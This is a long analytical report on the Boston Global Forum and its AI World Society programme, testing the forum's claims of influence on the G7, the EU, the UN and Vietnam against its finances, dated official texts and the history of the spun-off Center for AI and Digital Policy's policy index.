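# The influence of the Boston Global Forum's AI governance work: policy uptake, press, citations and outside assessment

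## What the Boston Global Forum is and how it works

The Boston Global Forum is a policy forum in Boston. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the 1988 Democratic presidential candidate, founded it in 2012 with Nguyen Anh Tuan, who had started the Vietnamese online newspaper VietNamNet, and two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch. The forum holds conferences, gives awards to public figures and publishes proposals for governing new technology. Since 2017 it has grouped many of those proposals under the AI World Society (AIWS), a programme on how governments, companies and citizens should live with artificial intelligence.

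The forum's leaders say that this work has reached the G7, the United Nations and dozens of governments. That is hard to verify because the forum, or people close to it, wrote most of the available material on the subject.

### From a yearly topic to AI

In *Message from Michael Dukakis, Chairman, Boston Global Forum*, Dukakis (2013) explained the new forum's purpose using the examples of climate change, social media, nuclear weapons and relations between the United States and China. AI was not among them. The forum then chose to study one topic a year. In 2014 it studied the territorial disputes in the South and East China seas, and after a year of talks the participants concluded that the region needed a new framework for peace. In 2015 it turned to cybersecurity.

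The columnist Llewellyn King (2015), in *Birth of an Institution in Boston*, wrote that the Forum had no headquarters, secretariat or paid staff. He reported that it held most of its meetings on the Harvard campus and used Patterson's office there as a base. King liked its energy but wondered whether it would ever find money and premises.

Dukakis traces AIWS to a meeting at his home in 2017. The launch announcement, Michael Dukakis Institute's *Gov. Michael Dukakis and Tuan Nguyen Launch Artificial Intelligence World Society (AIWS)*, set the broad aims of limiting the harm AI might do and promoting uses that benefit society. It also listed many things to build, including an ethical framework, standards and regulations, public services that use AI, and models for judging international conflicts. Scholars and technology companies would discuss these plans at monthly roundtables.

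The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation, which put out the announcement, is the forum's sister organisation. It describes itself as an offshoot of the forum founded in 2015, but its tax return gives 2018 as the year of formation. The name may have been in use before the institute was incorporated. Accounts also differ on which of the two organisations created AIWS. *The AIWS 7-layer model to build next generation democracy* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) credits the institute and gives the date as 22 November 2017. A later history by Nakayama, Nkemnkia and Lovejoy, in *AIWS*, credits the forum.

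In practice, the same few people run the forum and the institute. Dukakis chairs the forum and is president of the institute. Tuan is the forum's chief executive. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, he is also the institute's director, and Patterson is its research director. The two organizations publish reports jointly, and the institute's website carries the forum's statements alongside its own.

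### What the forum claims

In August 2025 Tuan told a trade publication for risk managers that the forum's network includes "partnerships with G7 nations, the United Nations and thought leaders" (Weldon, 2025, *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance*). In Tuan's view, these ties lead to solutions that others can put into practice and set the forum apart from purely academic or advocacy groups.

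Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence World Society* says that the AIWS network connects with governments of more than fifty countries, and it names the Government of Massachusetts and MIT as sponsors. It also promises to monitor how governments and companies use AI and to publicise those that break AIWS norms. Elsewhere the forum describes its concepts as "shaping groundbreaking international initiatives", but the initiatives it lists are all projects by the forum and its partners, such as the Social Contract for the AI Age (its 2020 statement of principles) and a planned "AIWS City".

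Yasuhide Nakayama and colleagues give the fullest account. Nakayama, a former Japanese state minister, sits on the forum's executive board. They list contributions to G7 summits from 2018, joint work with the Club de Madrid (an association of former presidents and prime ministers) from 2019, policy briefs at the Rīga Conference in Latvia, a book produced with a United Nations outreach programme, and "recognition" in 2023 at the civil-society track of India's G20 presidency. Much of this is the forum presenting its own work or sharing a platform. The "AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative" of 2019, for instance, took place at Harvard's Loeb House. The G20 item is a different kind of claim, that an outside gathering recognised a forum text.

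### Money and people

The forum calls itself a not-for-profit, but web searches found no tax return in its own name. *Michael Dukakis*, a page on the tax-data website Siviq, lists charity returns from 2013 to 2024 that name Dukakis as an officer. The list includes the institute and several other charities but not the forum. Siviq matches people by the spelling of their names, so the forum's absence is at most suggestive. The forum might file without naming Dukakis, or it might be small enough to file only a brief electronic notice.

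The institute does file returns, and its return for 2024 is the best available guide to the size of the operation. The return covers only the institute, and the forum may have money of its own that isn't included. The figures below come from Siviq, which reproduces every field of the electronic filing but doesn't provide an image of the form.

In 2024 the institute took in $232,616, nearly all of it in contributions, and spent $104,879. The spending it classed as programme expenses consisted of $39,882 for conferences and meetings, $12,944 for travel and $3,040 for photographers. It did not list research, publishing or grants to others as separate expenses. Most of the rest went on one officer's pay, outside services, advertising and accountancy. The institute reported no lobbying.

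The institute also reported no employees. Tuan, as treasurer, worked about twenty hours a week for $26,000. Dukakis and Patterson each worked about two hours a week without pay. These three are the entire voting board, and the institute counted none of them as independent. That may reflect how the preparer filled in the form, since the usual test of independence depends mainly on pay and business dealings, and two of the three were unpaid.

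The institute's income has been uneven. Contributions were $129,975 in 2020, $130,000 in 2021 and $139,668 in 2022. Cause IQ's *Michael Dukakis Institute* lists total revenue of one dollar for 2023, against expenses of $91,821. The institute evidently covered those expenses from savings, which had recovered to $254,927 by the end of 2024. Because it uses cash accounting, which counts money when it arrives, the drop in 2023 and the recovery in 2024 may mostly reflect the timing of a few gifts. Contributions averaged about $126,000 a year from 2020 to 2024.

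For comparison, WorldBoston, a small Boston non-profit forum that does not specialise in AI, had expenses of $768,753 in 2024, according to 990 Finder's *World Boston Inc*. That is about seven times the institute's spending.

The institute described three activities to the tax authorities:

- meetings and conferences in Tokyo with the Shinzo Abe Initiative, a project that Tuan co-founded in 2022 and that bears the name of the late Japanese prime minister;
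- meetings and conferences at Harvard to honour Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official;
- a conference at Harvard to give President Macron of France the forum's peace and security award.

The first two match entries in the Boston Global Forum's calendar for a conference at the Okura Hotel in Tokyo on 28 March 2024 and another at Loeb House on 30 April. So although the institute's accounts are not the forum's, they seem to cover at least part of the cost of the forum's events.

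The Forum could still have influence. Its accounts don't include the value of the unpaid time given by Dukakis, a former presidential candidate, and a group of well-known professors, and a telephone call from Dukakis costs nothing. With one part-time paid officer, the organisation can hold meetings and publish, but it has little capacity for slower policy work such as following a bill through committee, answering consultations or returning to the same officials month after month.

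### Conferences and accords

The Boston Global Forum often holds its events at Harvard. Its calendar for 2025 and 2026 includes events at Loeb House, the Harvard Faculty Club and Harvard Business School's Chao Center, as well as a ninety-minute Google Meet session billed as a summit. The calendar lists Harvard as the venue and the forum as the organiser, but on its tax return the institute described the Nelson events as conferences "with Harvard University". Neither document shows whether the forum rents the rooms or a faculty member arranges them, so the use of a Harvard venue is weak evidence that the university backs what the speakers propose.

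A conference on 1 May 2026, "America at 250: A Beacon for the AI Age", illustrates the format. The agenda in Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026) began with Patterson opening the day, followed by the presentation of a book with the same title as the conference and Tuan's introduction to "AIWS Trust Infrastructure", the programme's latest proposal. The forum then planned to present its peace and security award to the leaders of the United States and the American people. The programme also included two panels, and the Boston Global Forum (2026) announced that every panellist was an honoree of another of its awards, for AI pioneers. The forum's sister organisation, the Michael Dukakis Institute, later posted accounts of the conference on its own site, including *When a Nation Restricts a Model*. Some of the speakers are eminent in their fields, but nobody outside the forum, its honorees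 and its sister organisation had to judge the proposal.

Conferences also produce texts with formal names. Weldon's profile mentions a Boston Finance Accord for AI Governance 24/7, an Ethical Finance Charter, an Abe Financial AI Protocol and an accord on AI and finance platforms from Tokyo, as well as an AIWS Bank and a "Brands and Values Board". The Tokyo accord came from a conference that the forum itself hosted in March 2025. Weldon mentions no government that signed it, though the word "accord" will probably make readers think of an agreement between states. The forum had announced beforehand that the meeting would conclude with the accord, which is not unusual, since diplomats also draft communiqués before a summit opens. But when a forum event adopts such a text, that doesn't show that anyone else has accepted it.

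### What the websites carry

The forum and the institute publish through their own websites. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Publications* includes the Social Contract, a handful of reports, e-books about Dukakis and about the forum's events, and shorter posts that appeared about once a week in July 2026.

Those shorter posts come from several sources. One page of the institute's site, mostly from September and October 2024, has nine posts, none of them event notices. Four are articles or extracts from Time, MIT Technology Review, UN News and Fortune, with links to the originals, and a fifth summarises a Fox News story. The other four are the forum's own: a statement congratulating that year's Nobel laureates on their work in AI, a note on an article Tuan had written for a Vietnamese newspaper, an e-book on Dukakis's career and a report for the 2023 Rīga Conference.

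In three of the nine pieces, the forum describes itself as a pioneer or as pioneering since 2017. One of the three is a Time essay by Daniel Colson, *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously—Washington Must Too*. The sentence "BGF has been pioneering the AI World Society (AIWS) since 2017" appears between the essay's last paragraph and Colson's name, so a hurried reader could easily think that Colson had praised the forum in Time.

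By 2026 the institute was also writing commentary that tied outside news to its programme. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Artemis II Splashdown and the AIWS Vision of Human-Centered Progress* links a Moon mission to AIWS in its title, and on the same page the institute says that the themes of a large cybersecurity conference resonate with AIWS ideas. Such similarities are easy to find because many organisations have called for transparent and accountable AI, and a similarity between two texts does not show that whoever wrote one had read the other.

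### Telling influence from publicity

Small charities commonly publish their own news, and there is nothing improper in that, but it is likely to be one-sided as evidence. An organisation reporting on its own events will naturally record who came and what they said in its favour, and has little reason to follow up proposals that nobody used.

From here on, *uptake* means that a body uses a proposal it did not help to write, either in a text or in a decision. Attending a conference, accepting an award or co-hosting a session does not count. In late November 2026, the Michael Dukakis Institute posted a photograph in *AIWS* of Tuan with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. The photograph is good evidence that they met, but uptake would require something more, such as the government of Barbados putting a forum proposal into a policy paper.

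An *insider source* is a page by the forum, its officers, board members, signatories, award winners or partners, and an *independent source* is a page by someone with no such tie. Insiders are often the best authority on what the forum proposed and when, but they are poor sources on its effect, however senior they are. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a forum conference in December 2020 that her hosts were "at the forefront of research and debate", and Nakayama and colleagues end their history with her words. She was speaking as a guest, and the forum lists her among the contributors to one of its books. A Commission document that drew on a forum proposal would be much stronger evidence of the forum's influence.

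Descriptions published outside the forum don't necessarily assess its work either. NYU DRI's *Boston Global Forum* (2025), a one-paragraph entry on another organisation's website, calls it a "policy forum and convening platform", which is a fair description. The rest of the entry names the forum's initiatives and ends with its slogan about an "Age of Global Enlightenment", but gives no information on whether any of the initiatives had an effect.

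## What governments and international bodies took up

The forum has presented its proposals to presidents, diplomats and UN officials. Finding out whether any of them used the proposals requires comparing the forum's texts with the official ones and checking which came first.

### Awards and the von der Leyen speech

The forum gives two awards to world leaders. The older one, for peace and security, went to Shinzo Abe of Japan and Angela Merkel of Germany in 2015. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Honoring President von der Leyen at AI and Democratic Values* lists the next winners as UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon in 2016, then the presidents or former presidents Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia, Sauli Niinistö of Finland and Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga of Latvia. Ursula von der Leyen received the award in 2020, and Volodymyr Zelensky and the people of Ukraine received it in 2022.

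The other award is called World Leader in AI World Society. Boston Global Forum's *The 2018 BGF-G7 Summit Conference* (2018) announced the first winner, Angel Gurría, who then ran the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Later winners include Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, and Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance* also lists awards to Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to the United States, in 2021 and to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in 2025.

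These contacts are real, but an award normally honours something the winner has already done. The forum gave Gurría its award in 2018 for his existing contributions to AI policy, and the OECD adopted its AI principles a year later. This timing is as consistent with the OECD's work attracting the forum's attention as with the forum influencing the principles.

Von der Leyen's speech, given by video on 12 December 2020, is the example the forum's supporters cite most proudly. She praised the institute and said that the EU "proposes to start work on a Transatlantic AI Agreement", which would serve as a blueprint for standards based on shared values. The institute published the full text under the headline "President von der Leyen Calls for Transatlantic AI Agreement at Boston Global Forum".

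Von der Leyen did propose a Transatlantic AI Agreement in her speech, but the Commission had published the proposal ten days earlier, on 2 December, in its plan for relations with the incoming Biden administration. The European Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020) promises to "start work on a Transatlantic AI Agreement", followed by the same words about a blueprint for "regional and global standards aligned with our values". The speech also repeats the plan's call for a transatlantic dialogue on the responsibility of online platforms. Von der Leyen was presenting her own institution's policy to a friendly American audience, which politicians often do when they accept awards.

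The forum's own people knew this, because Marc Rotenberg, who then directed the institute's policy centre, had reported in a newsletter item before the event that the Commission had proposed the agreement that week. The forum announced the award on 6 December in *President of the European Commission Ursula von der Leyen honored* (2020), and the institute praised the new agenda by name in its press release.

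The Commission's plan does not mention the forum. It covers subjects from vaccines to carbon pricing to trade disputes, and its short passage on AI mentions facial recognition and a shared belief in "human-centric" AI. The forum could still have influenced the Commission earlier, since it had been calling for an international agreement on AI since 2018 and presumably contacted von der Leyen's office before 6 December. If anything, though, the forum followed the Commission. At the December conference Nazli Choucri, an MIT political scientist on the forum's board, outlined plans for an international AI accord that the institute described as "aligned with the vision of President von der Leyen".

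The United States and the EU announced an AI agreement in January 2023. The Star's *U.S. and EU to launch first-of-its-kind AI agreement* (2023) quotes an American official who called it the first sweeping one between the two sides. A speech two years earlier is not enough to connect the forum with the agreement. Boston Global Forum's *Treasure of AIWS City* (2022) calls that speech a "very valuable digital asset" of the forum's planned virtual city.

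### Papers for the G7

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, holds a summit each year, and many organisations send it suggestions. In 2016 Japan hosted the summit, and the forum focused on cybersecurity. Savage, Dukakis and colleagues (2016) made six requests in *Securing Cyberspace and the G7 Agenda*. The first was that the G7 promote a set of existing norms, or voluntary rules of conduct for states, as the "Ise-Shima Norms", named after the summit's location. A UN group of government experts had drawn up many of these norms, and the G20 had endorsed them in 2015.

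The second request was for the G7 to endorse efforts to improve ethical behaviour online, such as the forum's own Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security, which Tuan had conceived the year before. Under the code, countries should not support policies harmful to cyberspace, take private assets or information unlawfully, or use cyberspace to wrongly damage anyone's reputation.

Two weeks later the leaders issued the G7's Principles and Actions on Cyber. They welcomed the UN experts' report, urged all states to follow it, and repeated the G20's pledge against stealing trade secrets for commercial gain. This met much of the forum's first request. But every G7 country had already accepted those norms as a member of the G20, and five of the seven had sat on the UN expert group, so the leaders could have written the same passages without the forum's input. They credited the UN group,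 and the text contains neither the forum's code nor the name "Ise-Shima Norms".

The forum's account of the result was fairly careful. Its *G7 leaders approve historic cybersecurity agreement* (2016) described the forum as one of a number of organisations that had sent recommendations. *Creating a Safe and Prosperous Cyberspace*, by Maness, Reveron and colleagues, went further and said that the participating countries "considered" the forum's norms. All four authors had contributed to the forum's submission, and their footnote for the claim cites that same submission. The footnote is evidence that the forum sent a paper, but not that a government discussed it.

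The word "peace" is a better test, because it set the forum's code apart from the many other proposals. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, complained that the goal of a peaceful cyberspace was "conspicuous by its absence" from the G7 text. Cytryn, Choucri and colleagues (2016), from the forum's own circle, also observed in *Preventing Cyber Conflict* that the communiqué had no statements on cyber conflict.

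In 2018 the forum turned to AI. *The BGF-G7 Summit Report* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) set out a model with seven layers: principles, ethics, technical standards, national laws, international agreements, public services and business uses. The first layer defines anything with the characteristics of AI as an "AI Citizen", which must not endanger people or break the law and must be transparent enough for regular audits. The report also called on G7 leaders to sign an agreement prohibiting autonomous AI weapons and restricting AI development to peaceful purposes.

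The forum presented this report to David Alward, Canada's consul general in Boston. Canada hosted that year's G7 summit, and on 9 June the leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve commitments. The table compares the two documents.

| Idea | Forum's report, 25 April 2018 | Charlevoix statement, 9 June 2018 | Earlier G7 text with the idea |
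|---|---|---|---|
| AI centred on people | "People-centric" behaviour | "Human-centric AI" | Ministers in 2017 and March 2018 |
| Accountability | Regular audits | Industry to address accountability | Ministers in March 2018 |
| Privacy | Respect for people's privacy | Safeguards for privacy and personal data | Ministers in March 2018 |
| Rules for "AI Citizens" | Yes | No | – |
| Ban on autonomous AI weapons | Yes | No | – |

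The overlap is in the first three rows, and the G7 raised those ideas before the forum did. Its ministers called for a "human-centric approach" to AI at Turin in September 2017, two months before AIWS began. The G7 innovation ministers used the phrase again in Montreal on 28 March 2018, four weeks before the forum presented its report, and discussed trust, privacy and accountability at length (G7, 2018). The leaders at Charlevoix named both meetings as their starting points and did not mention the forum.

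The G7 leaders would almost certainly have endorsed human-centric AI without the forum's report, because their ministers already had. Their endorsement is therefore very weak evidence that they borrowed from the forum. An unusual phrase such as "AI Citizen" in a G7 communiqué would have been much stronger evidence, even without a footnote, but none appeared. The leaders instead gave much of their statement to jobs, training, women's participation and trade, which were hardly the forum's themes.

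The forum tried again in 2019, when France hosted the summit. According to the Boston Global Forum (2019) agenda, the French consul general in Boston spoke on France's view of AI and then received the forum's proposals on behalf of his government. A consul can forward proposals to the capital but does not draft the summit text.

### The Social Contract and the proposed accord

The forum became more ambitious after these summit papers. In September 2020 it issued AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age*, a plan for a whole society. The plan assigns rights and duties to individuals, governments, businesses, civil society and "AI assistants", which it treats as a fifth centre of power. People would have control over their own data and unrestricted access to the internet. Companies would submit to independent audits and have incentives to trade only with firms and countries that uphold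 the contract.

The text calls on governments to create a UN convention on AI and a specialised UN agency, and to form a Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance, which would act as "the global authority to enforce" the contract. It doesn't explain how states would come to accept such an authority or what the authority could do to a country that ignored it.

All ten signatories had ties to the forum or its partners. Dukakis, Tuan and Patterson ran the forum. Choucri sat on its board, and the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland appears on a later list of board members. David Silbersweig, a Harvard psychiatrist, had helped write the 2018 report. Rotenberg directed the institute's policy centre, and Cerf had received the forum's AI award the year before. Vīķe-Freiberga had won its peace award and co-chaired AIWS activities. Zlatko Lagumdžija belonged to the forum's partner, the Club de Madrid.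 None of the ten was a serving head of government, though Lagumdžija signed as "Prime Minister" of Bosnia and Herzegovina, an office he no longer held.

In January 2021 the forum proposed an AI International Accord. Its *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021) set three goals: a consensus on the accord's framework, an alliance to support it, and a system to record violations by governments and businesses. Choucri wrote the framework, *Framework for AI Global Accord*, which is based on the principles of fairness, responsibility, precaution and ethical integrity. She also proposed a code of ethics, certification for AI assistants and a scientific committee to review new systems.

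Choucri's framework is a guide for writing an agreement and contains no treaty articles that a government could accept or reject. She listed the work still to do, starting with a review of existing law. She also built openly on existing agreements and laws, including the Convention on Cybercrime and the EU's data protection law.

The Club de Madrid gave these texts their best platform. In September 2021, it and the forum held a three-day online "Policy Lab" that drew on the Social Contract's proposals, according to Club de Madrid's *Policy Lab*. The speakers included Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency (Zahn, 2021, *Policy Lab AI & Fundamental Rights*). The event was the closest the Social Contract came to uptake by another organisation, but it falls short because the Club was a partner in promoting the text and Vīķe-Freiberga had signed it as one of the Club's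 leading figures.

The alliance, now called the Global Alliance for Digital Governance, was launched at the same event. A year earlier the forum had wanted a global enforcement authority. Boston Global Forum's *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) describes the alliance as "not an organization" but a network for sharing resources, which the forum and AIWS would coordinate. The forum listed governments among those resources but named none that had joined.

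Most of the coordinators were already associated with the forum, but two worked in EU institutions: Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament, and Paul Nemitz, an official at the European Commission. They could plausibly have brought the forum's ideas into European lawmaking, but to show that they did, the forum would need to point to a text that Kaili or Nemitz changed because of those ideas.

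The Club and the forum planned further policy discussions every year until 2025. Progress on the accord was slower. In December 2021 Choucri told a forum symposium that "a more tangible goal would be needed" and suggested appointing an international team to negotiate a treaty (Boston Global Forum, *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action*, 2022). In May 2023 the forum was still calling for urgent action to turn the Social Contract and the accord "into reality" (Boston Global Forum, 2023). By 2026 the alliance's web page contained mostly outside news, speeches by well-known figures and reports of the forum's activities.

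### The UN and the Council of Europe

The forum's main partner at the UN was Academic Impact, an outreach programme that links the UN with universities. The programme invited the forum to contribute to a project for the UN's centennial, published a book with it, and co-organised a roundtable on the accord in April 2021. Academic Impact doesn't negotiate treaties, and working with it doesn't imply the support of member states.

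The UN's main proposals on AI came from a separate group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat. The advisers named the UN's climate panel and its committee on atomic radiation as models for the scientific panel. It also resembles Choucri's committee, but such panels were familiar long before the accord. The advisers were more cautious about the agency that the Social Contract had demanded, placing "An international AI agency?" under reflections on possible institutions.

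The timing doesn't support the case for the forum's influence either. The advisers traced their group to a proposal in the secretary-general's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation, which appeared some months before the Social Contract. Their comparison of seven AI initiatives outside the UN leaves out the forum's texts, but this is weak evidence against influence because all seven came from governments. A mention elsewhere in the report, such as in the annex on consultations, would show that the advisers had heard from the forum, but not that they had used its ideas.

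The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced an international convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which was closer to what the forum had asked for. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists the OECD, UNESCO and the EU among those that took part in the talks. The convention shows that the forum was right to think such an agreement possible, but it isn't evidence that the negotiators worked from the forum's draft. Whether they or the UN advisers cited the Social Contract or the accord remains unconfirmed.

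### Vietnam

The forum reports its warmest official reception in Vietnam, which is unsurprising given Tuan's career there. According to a headline on the Michael Dukakis Institute's website, the country's prime minister called for the use of the "Community Innovation Economy", an idea from the forum's circle for an economy in which citizens use AI and other digital tools to create value for their communities and earn rewards for it.

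If the prime minister gave ministries such an instruction, it would be the clearest case of government uptake in the forum's history, much more significant than praise in a speech or a polite letter. The headline doesn't make clear which he did. Confirming an instruction would require a Vietnamese government record that names the idea and assigns someone to act on it. The forum's circle also reports a 2018 award to Tuan from the state broadcaster and a May 2026 roundtable with the state telecoms group VNPT. Vietnamese sources have confirmed neither, though nothing contradicts them. Even if confirmed, they would show only esteem and access.

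The evidence of contact is somewhat better for one province, Khanh Hoa, on Vietnam's south-central coast. Club de Madrid's *A rights-based agenda for the governance of AI and digital societies* (2021) lists senior officials from the province as participants in a roundtable with the forum. The Club added that Khanh Hoa would host its 2022 policy dialogue. The joint work also received private money. The Club thanks Novaland, a Vietnamese property developer, for its "invaluable support" of that work in *Digitalisation and Good Governance*.

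The forum also reports that Khanh Hoa University held a seminar in December 2025 honouring Tuan and a book on AIWS, and that a leader of the national union of science associations hosted a meeting with the forum in Hanoi in January 2026. Hoa Lam Group, a Vietnamese company, has reportedly begun to implement an AIWS model for healthcare. Only this last report concerns putting an idea into practice, and it would be much more persuasive with a description of what the company's patients or staff now do differently.

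### Influence without a citation

The forum can reasonably reply that comparing published texts would miss any influence it had through conversation, because officials rarely cite conversations. A minister may hear an argument over lunch at Harvard, repeat it in a meeting months later and forget where it came from. The forum has put its case to people who could act on it, including a Commission president and a UN envoy.

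Any organisation that holds conferences with important guests could say the same, so it is worth looking for other kinds of evidence, and some ought to exist. The 2016 summit is probably the best place to start, because the Boston Global Forum said in *BGF-G7 Summit Initiative Conference presents final proposals* (2016) that it had been working with Japanese officials on its proposals. If an early draft of the G7 text lacked a point and a later one included it in the forum's words, that would be strong evidence, especially alongside minutes showing who suggested the change. A memoir or interview in which an official credited the forum with changing their mind would also help.

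Outsiders can request some government papers under freedom of information laws in Japan, Canada and the EU. The forum, which handed its proposals to Canadian and French diplomats, could also check its own files for replies. A reply describing what either government did with the proposals would be more informative than photographs of the handover.

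## The policy centre that began at the forum's institute and left

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is one project from the forum's circle that did find users elsewhere. It publishes a ranking of governments' AI policies, now in its sixth edition. CAIDP began inside the Michael Dukakis Institute in July 2020, was independent by the end of 2021, and has grown mostly since leaving.

### The launch

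Marc Rotenberg, the centre's founding director, was already well known in privacy law. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, he had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington from 1994 to 2020. He had also helped draft the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement of principles. When the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced his arrival on 1 July, it gave the new centre the jobs of promoting the forum's planned Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance and assessing how countries were handling AI.

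Rotenberg later wrote that leaving EPIC "was not in the plan" and that he hadn't been sure what would come next. He credited Tuan with bringing him to the institute. Dukakis said they had already worked with him for several years.

Rotenberg also had a model for the second job, a survey of privacy law around the world that he and other privacy advocates had published since the 1990s. The first edition was a couple of dozen pages, stapled by hand. By 2006 the survey had more than 1,100 pages and 6,000 footnotes, and several hundred experts were contributing to it. He proposed a similar survey for AI that would check each country against international standards that governments had already accepted.

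### How the first index worked

The result was the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020). Its subtitle, "The AI Social Contract Index", came from the forum's Social Contract for the AI Age. The index covered the 25 largest economies plus Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. Rotenberg edited it, and 23 volunteers did the research.

The researchers asked the same twelve questions about every country. A "yes" earned one point, "partly" half a point, and "no" or "unclear" nothing, so the highest possible score was 12. The table shows the points for three countries.

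| Question | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has it endorsed the OECD's AI principles? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is it carrying them out? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is it carrying that out? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5. Can the public take part in making AI policy? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6. Are its AI policy documents easy to get? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
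| 7. Does it have independent oversight of AI? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8. Does its policy name goals such as fairness and accountability? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Do people have a legal right to know how an algorithm judged them? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10. Does it support the Universal Guidelines for AI? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11. Does it support the Social Contract? | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12. Did its data protection agency sponsor two international resolutions on AI? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
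| **Total** | **10.5** | **7.5** | **5.0** |

The United States' half points reflect a mixed record. On public participation, the White House had set up a process for comment on new AI rules, but the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, had tried to keep its deliberations secret. That lasted until a federal court ruled, in a case brought by Rotenberg's former organisation, EPIC, that the commission had broken open-government law. On the right to an explanation, the country had no general law, though California had just passed one. On oversight, it had no privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on several complaints about AI. With five full points and five half points, the United States scored 7.5, which put it in the third of five tiers. Germany was alone in the first, and Kazakhstan came last with 2.5.

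Rotenberg pointed out a weakness of the method in his preface: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." Governments earn points on questions 1, 3, 8 and 12 for signing or stating something, and China earned three of its five points that way.

No country could get a full point on Question 11 because governments had no formal way to endorse the Social Contract. The researchers gave half a point to countries whose policies looked similar to it. Ten countries qualified, including Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, although the Social Contract is meant for democracies. Without that half point, Saudi Arabia would have scored 5.5, the same as Indonesia in the fourth tier.

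The ranking also contained arithmetic errors. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Russia's add up to 6.0, not the printed 5.0, and three countries with 6.0 were in the tier above it. Haste may explain some of this. The forum called the work a "year-long assessment" in its announcement, *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020), but the centre was then five months old, and Rotenberg wrote that the project had come together "in a few months".

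Most of the findings were about law and public protest. The researchers found that governments were building AI safeguards on top of existing data protection law, and that few uses of AI were as controversial as facial recognition in public places. They recommended that countries stop using facial recognition for mass surveillance.

Their first finding matters more for judging the forum. They counted hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI and concluded that only the OECD and G20 principles had "significantly shaped the policies and practices of national governments". The institute itself published that conclusion three years after AIWS began. An organisation has little reason to understate its own influence, so this is unusually good evidence that AIWS had not yet changed what governments did.

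### Leaving the institute

In early 2021 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was still part of the institute. The winter 2021 issue of the centre's *CAIDP Quarterly* (2022) called it "a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute", asked readers to send donations to the institute's address in Boston, and listed Tuan among the senior managers. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, a page still online, advertised a film screening by "CAIDP at the Michael Dukakis Institute" for 7 April 2021.

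The Center for AI and Digital Policy was a separate organisation by the end of 2021. It says it received its own charitable tax status on 20 December 2021, as a non-profit incorporated in Washington, and its list of former board members also goes back only to that year. The split therefore probably happened between April and December. Web searches found no announcement of it, and the reasons and terms remain unknown, including what happened to the institute's copyright in the first index.

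The two sides seem to have parted without a public quarrel. A March 2022 post on the forum's website, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021*, described the second edition as CAIDP's work but did not mention that the series had started at the forum's sister organisation.

CAIDP doesn't mention it either. It doesn't name the institute or the forum in its account of itself, and on its web pages about the index it says only that CAIDP published the first edition. Neither Dukakis nor Tuan is listed among its current or former board members. Seven of the 23 researchers on the first index stayed with Rotenberg and have since sat on CAIDP's board.

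### What CAIDP did next

The Center for AI and Digital Policy dropped the subtitle from its index with *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022), which covered 50 countries. The index covered 75 countries in 2023 and 80 in both 2024 and 2025. In the 2023 edition, Canada, Japan and South Korea tied for first place. The United States was at the bottom of the third tier, level with Peru and just ahead of China.

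The latest edition came out in 2026. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in Toronto, reported that it covered 90 countries in 1,739 pages and had 1,483 contributors. CAIDP placed Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in the top tier. It moved the United States down to the third tier, citing the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments on AI.

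The questions also changed. The 2026 list has one on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and one on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but no longer includes the one about the Social Contract.

CAIDP has so many contributors because it trains them. Its AI Policy Clinic teaches research and advocacy, and the clinic's students and graduates help write the country reports. The clinic is free, according to the European Law Institute, which lists CAIDP as an institutional fellow. It started in early 2021, while CAIDP was still at the forum's institute, and its first class included students from Georgetown's law school. By spring 2022, more than 100 people had applied for the introductory course and about 60 had earned a certificate.

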